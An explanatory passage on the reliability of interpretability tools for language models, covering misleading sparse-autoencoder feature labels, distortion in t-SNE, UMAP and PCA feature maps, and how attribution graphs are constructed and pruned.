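A dashboard could also mislead by showing a convincing pattern for a direction that has no meaning in the model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in BERT, a language model from 2018. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described events and began with a date, and the sentences from novels were about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of the neuron.

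Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set contained top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, but also in 27 of 33 sets for randomly chosen directions. Both found one in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Across the four collections, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

Random directions produce patterns because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Similarly, the northernmost houses in a city are close together and probably have something in common, such as their age. But "north" doesn't mean "old", and in another city the northernmost houses will have something else in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that each collection occupied its own region of BERT's activations,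 which explains why the pattern changed between collections. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with restrictions to test how much learned directions improve on random ones. In the mildest version, each feature's direction started at random and could move no more than about 37 degrees. The labels of these features scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE, on a test where guessing would score 0.5. The restricted SAE also did about as well as the normal one when researchers used its features to edit facts in the model's output.

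Stricter versions did worse. When the researchers gave random, fixed values to the part of the SAE that determines when each feature is active, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. When they fixed the directions completely, the SAE reproduced the model's activations much less accurately and was less useful for editing facts. The near tie depends on allowing some learning, and 37 degrees allows quite a lot. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict on SAEs. A high label score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, because SAEs can get high scores even when their learning is restricted.

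Another experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, so it was possible to check which ones an SAE found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of four kinds of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so that figure could not be used to tell which SAE had found the most true features.

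Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried a different control, with results more favorable to SAEs. They shuffled the weights of their small language model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its features each responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. Their judgment was informal, but it suggests that features from the trained model reflect something the model learned as well as patterns in the text.

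### Coffee, coffins and the evidence from steering

Ronge and colleagues examined individual features of Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, using SAEs and labels from Neuronpedia. One feature labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". It seems to respond to the letters "coff" in any word. A test with random counterexamples would probably not have caught this, because few random passages mention coffins.

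Steering did reveal that the label was wrong. Given the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model continued with "coffin". Strongly suppressing the feature made the model write words such as "casket" instead. This effect matched the feature's activations.

Other labels were misleading in less obvious ways. A feature labelled as about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone. It responded to words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison". Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but differed in their activations and their effects on the output. The researchers also compared five coffee features within one layer, choosing ten terms to suit each label. The matching feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. An overseer who searched for "coffee" and picked the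 most suitable label would therefore have had little idea which feature they were getting.

The same problem affects concepts that matter more to overseers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few typical words into text without reasoning activated 45% to 90% of these features, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote passages that activated the features but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't activate them. These features seem to respond more to the style of reasoning than to reasoning itself.

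Some features do pass demanding tests. Ronge and colleagues found another coffee feature, in a middle layer, that was active on an English passage about coffee and on its German and Japanese translations. Its activation rose steadily across four groups of new sentences, which ranged from unrelated to clearly about coffee. Amplifying the feature made the model name coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink, and suppressing it stopped the model from mentioning coffee in a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. The feature missed "ristretto" and "crema", but its label still describes it fairly. More abstract features, such as one for regret and sadness, also behaved as their labels suggested.

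The Arabic feature passed similar tests. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second copy of their model from a different random starting point, and its SAE had a feature whose activations correlated with the Arabic feature's at 0.91. Two separate training runs are unlikely to produce the same feature by accident. But both teams picked their successful examples by hand, so the examples show that good features exist without showing how common they are.

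Steering results can also mislead when a page shows only one steering strength. When Ronge and colleagues slightly amplified a tennis feature, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. They had to amplify it more before the model mentioned tennis. The same feature could look broken or perfect, depending on which strength the page showed.

A reader also can't use the label to predict the steering results. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and gave each an average score for its labels and another for how well its features steered the model. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so in roughly 65% of pairs, the SAE with better labels also steered better. When they used only the features that changed the model's next word the most, the correlation disappeared. They compared whole SAEs, not single features,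 but the result is a good reason to treat the label and the steering results as separate evidence. This also applies to attribution graphs, where researchers often use such labels to name the nodes.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help experts find out which automatic labels are wrong and why. It covers 16,384 features of the open model Gemma 2 9B. Each feature has 20 activating texts, drawn equally from four levels of activation, and labels from three language models. Each label has scores for detection, fuzzing and similarity in meaning to the activating texts. The system also groups phrases on which all three models' labels agree, though agreement doesn't prove a label right. Disagreement is a useful warning that a label may be wrong.

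Three researchers experienced with SAEs each spent about two hours sorting the features into five categories. They first compared pairs of similar features, then judged whether the labels were adequate, and finally looked for the cause of each failure. Each researcher gave a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand, since none could inspect thousands. A program trained on these decisions sorted the rest.

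| Category | What it means | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels match the texts | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The texts have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The labels miss a pattern in the spelling or form of words | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels miss a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
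| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three experts put roughly half the features in the first category. They found that most failures came from the SAE, not from the models that wrote the labels, so better labels would not help with those features. The experts agreed much less about the two kinds of missed pattern, so the smaller numbers in the table are not reliable.

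To check the results, one author worked with a language model to categorise the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. Agreement was measured with an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity for each category and averages across categories, with 1 as a perfect score. Simple rules based on the label scores reached 0.36, and the experts' overall results reached 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41. The experts' own decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but those the program had extended from them scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The experts were therefore much better than the rules when they sorted features themselves, but their overall results lost most of that advantage when the program extended their decisions to features they had not looked at.

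The experts and the rules also made different mistakes. The rules identified only 10% of the noisy features and classed most of them as well explained. The experts identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features, but also rejected more good labels. The experts' mistakes are safer for an overseer who is worried about relying on a meaningless feature.

Combining all three experts' decisions raised the score to 0.62. Kim and colleagues conclude that several experts are better than one, but the comparison favours the group because the test used only features that at least one expert had inspected. The group therefore had a human decision for every feature. Most of the improvement came from replacing the program's decisions with human ones, and majority voting added very little.

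The sessions also showed how a label can influence what a reader sees. One expert read the explainers' shared phrases before the texts. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and the expert found few examples of it and rejected the labels. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the labels. This expert reversed three decisions in this way. The other two experts usually formed their own idea from the texts first and did not have this problem. Three people are too few to prove the cause, but a dashboard could easily hide the label until the reader has looked at the texts.

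The study had no control group, so it can't show whether experts would have done worse with an ordinary dashboard. The experts also didn't have to predict how a feature would respond to new text or say how sure they were of their decisions. One expert asked for a way to type in a sentence and see whether the feature became active. Neuronpedia already allows this, and it is the simplest way for a reader to look for passages where a feature should become active but doesn't.

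## Can distances on a map of features be trusted?

A map shows each feature as a dot on one page, so an overseer can look for groups of related features and decide which dashboards to read. This works only if dots that are close together represent related features.

Any flat map of Gemma 2 2B's features has to reduce each feature's direction from 2,304 numbers to two coordinates, which discards most of the information about which features are close to one another.

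### Four points that do not fit on a page

Suppose four features are all at distance 1 from one another. In three dimensions, they can be the corners of a pyramid whose edges all have length 1. On a flat page, at least one distance must be wrong, because three dots can form a triangle with sides of length 1, but no fourth position is at distance 1 from all of them. If the four dots form a square with sides of length 1, the two diagonal pairs are √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, apart. A reader would conclude that each feature has two close relatives and a more distant one, even though all four features are equally far apart in the data.

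The problem grows with the number of dimensions. A page has room for only three points that are all equally far apart, while a space with 2,304 dimensions has room for 2,305. Real features can come close to this. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined features from models of single cells. The average cosine similarity between features was 0.0007, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Perpendicular vectors of length 1 are always the same distance apart (1.41), so most of these features were about equally far from one another. A map of them was a shapeless cloud, so the researchers instead drew a network of features that tended to be active together.

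### What each method keeps

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. It plots the points along these two directions and ignores the rest. Like a shadow, the plot can make two points look closer together than they are, but never further apart. For example, the pyramid can cast a square shadow with diagonals of length 1 and sides of length 0.71. If the variation were spread evenly over 2,304 directions, a PCA plot would show less than 0.1% of it.

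t-SNE, introduced in 2008, concentrates on near neighbours. It gives each pair of points a similarity *p* in the original space and a similarity *q* on the page, then moves the dots to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Two neighbours with a *p* of 0.01 but a *q* of only 0.001 add 0.01 × log 10 = 0.023 to the sum. A distant pair has a *p* of almost zero, so its own term stays close to zero whether its dots are 5 or 15 centimetres apart. The user also sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point.

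UMAP, from 2018, links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, often 15. It then arranges the dots to keep linked points close together and others apart. Like t-SNE, it preserves neighbourhoods much better than long distances.

| What the reader sees | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Two dots close together | Weak evidence of similarity, because the points may differ in a direction not shown | Fairly good evidence of similarity, but some neighbours are false and some real ones are missing |
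| Two clusters far apart | The clusters are at least this far apart, if the plot keeps the original scale | Little evidence of how different the clusters are |
| A large or small cluster | How spread out the cluster is in the two directions shown | Almost nothing about how spread out the cluster is |
| Empty space between groups | A real gap, although groups that overlap may also be separate | Possibly a real gap, possibly a product of the method |

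In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) showed several of these problems using artificial data whose structure they knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE drew them at about the same size, because it expands dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones. They also made three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another. A plot with a perplexity of 50 showed this correctly, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexity values they tried gave a good picture.

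Even the clusters on a map can be false. When Wattenberg and colleagues mapped 500 random points from 100 dimensions, a perplexity setting of 2 produced dramatic clumps. A setting of 30 spread the dots evenly, which was more accurate because random points in so many dimensions are roughly equally far apart.

Even a perplexity of 30 can produce false patterns. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) scattered 2,000 points at random over a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. PCA reproduced the sheet perfectly, while t-SNE with a perplexity of 30 created patterns that were not in the data. Two common quality scores were nearly the same for both pictures, because each point had kept most of its neighbours.

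Ros and colleagues propose a score for the empty space between the dots. They divide the map into triangles with dots at the corners and compare each triangle's share of the total area with its share in the original space. If a triangle covers 2% of the map but only 0.5% of the original area, its score is (2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The map colours stretched triangles like this one red and compressed ones blue, so a reader could see which gaps to doubt.

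Earlier work proved that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated clusters. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE map with clear clusters could also have come from data in which the clusters are arbitrarily weakly separated. An overseer who sees two distinct clusters of features therefore can't tell from the map alone how well separated they are in the original data.

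### How people read the dots

People tend to treat distance as difference even when nobody tells them to. In *Testing the First Law of Cognitive Geography on Point-Display Spatializations*, Montello, Fabrikant and colleagues (2003) showed 44 students dots that stood for documents. The students judged whether document A was more similar to document 1 or document 2, on a scale from 1 (much more similar to document 1) to 9 (much more similar to document 2), with 5 meaning no difference. When document 1 was much closer to A, the average answer was 4.0. When the two distances were equal but A and document 2 belonged to the same visible clump, the average was 6.7. In these examples, a clump influenced people more than a large difference in distance did, which is worrying because t-SNE can create clumps from random data.

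Casasanto (2008) found a similar effect with words and pictures on a screen. When people compared abstract ideas or properties they could not see, they rated items as more similar if the items were closer together. When they compared visual appearance, they rated closer items as less similar. Features are usually about ideas, so the first result is more relevant to feature maps.

In the largest of these experiments, *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had 60 people draw loops around groups of dots on maps of eight datasets, made with 12 methods, and compared their selections with known answers. When people had to identify the clusters, 89% of the points they selected with UMAP, and 85% with t-SNE, were in the right group. The other tasks were much harder. Averaged over all methods, only 32% of the points people selected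 were in the correct cluster when they had to find the one nearest to a highlighted cluster, and 29% when they had to find the densest. In the nearest-cluster task, choosing another cluster at random would have been right about 28% of the time, given the number of clusters in each dataset.

Even the good results probably overstate how well people would do with a map of features. Xia and colleagues chose datasets of at most 1,083 points, with clusters that at least one method could visibly separate. Other volunteers, who knew the number and size of the true groups, had already picked the best settings. Without this preparation, people may do much worse. *An Examination of Grouping and Spatial Organization Tasks for High-Dimensional Data Exploration* (2020) cites a study in which visual inspection failed to match the data's true classes in more than half of cases.

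Researchers disagree about whether PCA would solve the problem with distances. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, recommend PCA for comparing clusters and cite the experiment by Xia and colleagues as support. But in the experiment's nearest-cluster task, 44% of the points people selected with UMAP were correct, compared with 39% with PCA. People's selections with PCA included more of the correct cluster (74%, compared with 54% with UMAP), which can happen when clusters run together on the map and people select several at once. Computational tests favour PCA for preserving distances, but the experiment doesn't show that people can make good use of this.

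People also prefer some maps for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Xia and colleagues' participants ranked UMAP best at separating clusters and a method called NMF worst. Yet in the nearest-cluster task the two were almost equally precise, and people selected more of the correct cluster with NMF than with any other method. In *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that people favour visually striking maps over faithful ones, especially when colours mark the groups and viewing time is short.

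Experts still misread these maps despite warnings. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and found that researchers often used t-SNE and UMAP to compare distances or densities, even in papers published after the best-known guides to the two methods. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Of 12 interviewees who regularly make such maps, three said they used UMAP partly because reviewers might criticise any other method.

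### Maps of directions and maps of labels

Readers of a feature map also need to know what the distances were calculated from. Some maps use the features' directions in the model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, presents a UMAP of this kind as a way to explore the features, not as evidence of how they are organised.

Other maps use the features' labels. *ConceptViz* (2025) and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describe tools that turn each label into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then arrange the dots by those numbers. Two dots are close if a language model described the features in similar terms. The feature labelled "references to coffee" that also responds to "coffin" would therefore appear among the drinks, and the three features that share this label but behave differently would be in almost the same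 place. Even a perfect method for flattening the data would not correct these mistakes, because they are already in the labels.

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) position features by their directions and use labels only to choose which features to show. The user loads a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and the tool displays features whose labels are similar enough to a concept on the list. This leaves out many features that would clutter the map, but also any relevant feature with a bad label.

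The tool draws a network called a ball mapper graph beside a UMAP. To build the graph, it covers the features with overlapping balls of a chosen radius in the original space. Each ball becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if their balls share a feature. For the four points at distance 1, a radius of 0.9 gives four unconnected nodes, and a radius of 1 gives a single node containing all four. Neither graph shows some pairs as closer than others, but the radius determines which graph the reader sees. By default, the tool shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features, so the size of a group partly reflects this limit.

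In one example, two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space. The UMAP did not preserve their closeness, but the network kept them in one node. Another node connected food with animals by grouping sugar, honey and bee. Readers should rely on these connections rather than the distances between nodes, because the tool positions nodes either by their average place on the UMAP or to make the network easy to read.

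*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) describes Concept Explorer, a tool that mainly addresses crowding. It arranges the labels of 36,864 features from the small model SmolLM2 on several levels. The top level shows only representative features, and selecting one opens a more detailed map of the features around it. For example, one representative stood for 20 features, which separated into groups such as programming symbols, placeholders and list separators. Isolated dots may represent rare concepts, but a dot can also be isolated because the language model that wrote its label worded it unusually, so the reader still has to check the texts that activate the feature.

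### Finding a feature and understanding it

Yan and colleagues demonstrate their tool with examples but report no user study, and the same is true of Marcílio-Jr and Eler. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with 12 computer science students who had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then another 20 to find and check a feature for a concept of their choice. Afterwards, they rated the tool from 1 to 5.

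The students rated the map 4.50 for helping them understand how the features were distributed, and the tool's other five views scored between 4.42 and 4.58. One student said the map did not always separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues report no accuracy scores and had no group using another tool, so it is unclear whether the map helped the students choose better features. The tool also highlights the features whose labels best match the user's query, and the students might have done equally well with a plain list of those.

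An example from the same paper shows why it helps to read a feature's activating texts after finding it on the map. A user searched for "plant" and found a feature labelled as being about plants, located among the environmental topics. On reading its activating texts, the user found one in which "plant" meant a factory, so the feature seemed to respond to the word as well as to vegetation.

In another example, a user looked for features that activate on superhero names. Three of these features were in clusters labelled technical, medical and scientific, far from the superhero feature the user had started with. A fourth was close to the starting feature on the map, but further tests showed it responded to Harry Potter and not to Hercules. To measure what a map adds, researchers could give one group the map and another a ranked list of labels, count how many people in each group find a suitable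 feature, and then ask them to predict which new sentences will activate that feature.

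## How is an attribution graph made, and what does it leave out?

Researchers drew the first circuit diagrams largely by hand. In 2020 Chris Olah and his co-authors defined a circuit as part of a network, with directions in the activations as its nodes and the weights between them as its arrows. They worked on image classifiers, where some neurons respond to recognisable visual patterns and can serve as nodes.

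Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, so researchers often drew diagrams of larger components instead, such as attention heads. The best-known example is for indirect object identification, the task GPT-2 performs when it completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by Wang found in 2022 that a small part of GPT-2 contributed causally to this behaviour, and that disabling most of the rest made little difference. The team's diagram shows which components matter to the task as a whole.

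An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and its nodes are features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one, using a small 18-layer research model and Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the steps make the graph easier to read by leaving out part of what the model computes.

### Building a substitute for part of the model

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a block of neurons called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues replace only the MLPs, using a relative of the SAE called a transcoder. An SAE learns to reproduce the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Because the transcoder's features replace the MLP's neurons, researchers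 can calculate how one feature affects another without tracing the effect through those neurons.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The estimated output of the MLP in layer 3, for example, is:

ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ a₁ + W₂→₃ a₂ + W₃→₃ a₃

Here a₁ is the list of feature activations in layer 1, and W₁→₃ is the table of weights that those features use to contribute to layer 3. As with an SAE, training penalises both errors and feature activity. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token, and an average error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

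Cross-layer features make the graph shorter. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step path entirely through Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the shorter one could not. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph is easier to read but less faithful to it.

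To test the substitute, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs at once and compared the most likely next token with the original model's. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the two tokens matched on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors can also accumulate, because errors in early layers change the input to later ones.

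*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues for a higher standard, under which a replacement model should fully explain behaviour on its own, and changes to it should have the same effects as changes to the original. A replacement model that gives a different answer from the original on half the test prompts falls well short of the first requirement.

### Making the answer match on one prompt

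Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They measure the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate, and add it back as a fixed correction called an error node. They also copy the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the activations from the original model's run on the prompt. The attention patterns determine how much each token takes from earlier ones. With these changes, the local replacement model's activations and output match the original's exactly.

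This match is only weak evidence that the explanation is good. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. Suppose one number in an MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder's estimate is 8.5. The error node adds the missing 1.5. If a researcher then switches off a feature and the estimate falls to 6, the error node still adds 1.5, so the local replacement model gives 7.5, but the original model might give 5 or 9.

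Error nodes have arrows leaving them but none arriving, and nobody can label them. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request that the user had disguised with odd capitals and scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that never passes through an error node.

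Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from errors. The completeness score is then 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if all paths have two steps, but only 0.33 if they have five, which helps explain why shorter paths are useful. On one prompt from the 18-layer model, the cross-layer and layer-by-layer graphs had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Later gains have been smaller. *Cross-Layer TopK* introduced a way of training cross-layer transcoders that beat a layer-by-layer version by 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness, averaged over 100 prompts.

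### What an arrow means

Because the attention patterns and rescaling factors are fixed, each arrow's value is a simple product:

A = a × w

Each arrow's value is a × w, where a is the activation of the feature at the start of the arrow and w is the weight connecting it to the feature at the end. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows. For example, three features with activations of 2, 5 and 1 might have weights of 1.5, −0.4 and 3 to a fourth feature. Their arrows have values of 3, −2 and 3, which add up to 4. If the fourth feature's threshold is 1, it becomes active. The second feature has the highest activation of the three, but its negative weight makes the fourth feature less active.

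The weight w combines every route between the two features that doesn't pass through another feature. Some routes stay at the same token, and others go through one or more attention heads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that dozens of attention components can contribute to a single arrow. The graph therefore shows that information moved from one token to another, but not which heads moved it or why.

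On some prompts, this gap hides the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its graph has arrows from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model picked that word because it followed "Aunt". Another prompt gives three options for the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes many of their graphs "essentially useless".

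The graph also omits inactive features, which can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. The model responds with an apology when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers basketball. An ordinary graph for the Jordan prompt would leave out any completely suppressed feature. The researchers found these features by comparing the two prompts, so they needed some idea of what to look for beforehand.

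### Deciding which nodes to keep

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calculated arrows for only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs did not fit easily in memory.

To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues first ignore the signs of the arrows and express each one as a share of all the input to the node it reaches. They then multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths to the output. Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature X and 40% from feature Y. A third feature, Z, supplies half of X's input and a quarter of Y's. Z's influence on the output is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. If A is the table of all these shares, A² gives the influence of two-step paths, A³ that of three-step paths, and so on, so the total is A + A² + A³ + …

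Ignoring the signs means that a feature may count as influential even if it raises the output through one path and lowers it equally through another, and so has no overall effect for this prompt.

The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. It then prunes the arrows in a similar way. The default settings typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the arrows, while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

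| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers describe their pruning thresholds as arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph manageable. This acronym graph is small, but others often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows after pruning, so they need one more step before they fit in a simple diagram.

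### Supernodes are a human choice

Researchers merge features into supernodes. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model writes "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive arrows to the same later nodes, so the researchers put them in one box.

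Other boxes group features that have less in common. In a graph about Michael Jordan's sport, one supernode combines features for "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, as well as some that respond to several unrelated things. One of these is more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Including it is reasonable if it plays the same role as the others on this prompt, but readers who see only the box's label won't know it is there.

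Supernodes are needed partly because features are often narrower than the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A supernode labelled "say 'during'" would therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it harder to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

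No automatic method the researchers tried could produce all the groups they needed. They did not measure how coherent their groups were, leaving readers to judge. They also did not measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explain, because they deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem. The completeness scores in the table therefore apply to pruned graphs, not to the much simpler diagrams most readers see. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the manual work, but in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) human experts still derive the final circuit.

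### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is an unusually good test because researchers can check a feature on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activations on a grid. For example, a feature that responds to a particular total appears as a diagonal line. The plots also showed that some labels were wrong. The researchers had thought from example texts alone that one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

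The diagram for 36 + 59 has several parallel paths. One uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Others use the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate the total, and one of their features stands for a sum of about 92. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the paths together give the right answer.

The features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, are a necessary intermediate step. Before a feature's threshold applies, its input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both positive, at least one of the other two must be positive, so a feature that responded to every way of making 5 would also respond to some sums of 4 or 6. Once the model has features for particular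 pairs, later features can collect all the pairs that give the same total.

To test the diagram, the researchers reversed the activations of one supernode at a time and observed the effects on the others. Suppressing the features for either number's last digit also suppressed the later features for 6 + 9 and for a sum ending in 5, but left the path that estimates the total mostly intact. Suppressing the features for either number's approximate size disrupted the estimate and left the last-digit path mostly intact. This is good evidence that the two calculations are largely separate.

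The answers are harder to explain. When the researchers suppressed the 6, the model answered 98, as would be expected if it still estimated the total correctly but added 9 to itself to get the last digit (9 + 9 = 18). By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92 (6 + 6 = 12), but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns. If the last digits had been random, at least one of the two would have matched the prediction 19% of the time.

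A later test of the same feature gave a clearer result. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the 6 + 9 feature is also active in academic citations. One example was volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the labels suggested, although the text contained no explicit addition problem.

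### What interventions confirm

Some of a graph's predictions are almost certain to hold when tested. Suppose feature A has an arrow to feature B, B has one to C, and C makes a certain word more likely. The researchers calculated the arrow from A to B using fixed weights and attention patterns, and they keep the same attention patterns fixed when they weaken A, so B will almost inevitably weaken too. Checking whether C also weakens and the word becomes less likely is more informative, because the original model might not use that chain at all.

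For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the step through Texas, because someone who knew only the graph could have predicted the new answer.

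Ameisen and colleagues had a lot of freedom in how they ran such tests. They usually changed a whole supernode at once and, from several ranges of layers, chose the one with the largest effect. They also often had to push features well below zero to change the output. In the acronym example, reversing the features for saying "A" had only a minor effect, but reversing them five times as strongly had a clear one. They suspect that large changes are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues did at least choose their labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects.

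In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn, measured how much later features changed, and compared this with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which effects would be large. The researchers also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so claims about short chains are safer than claims about long ones.

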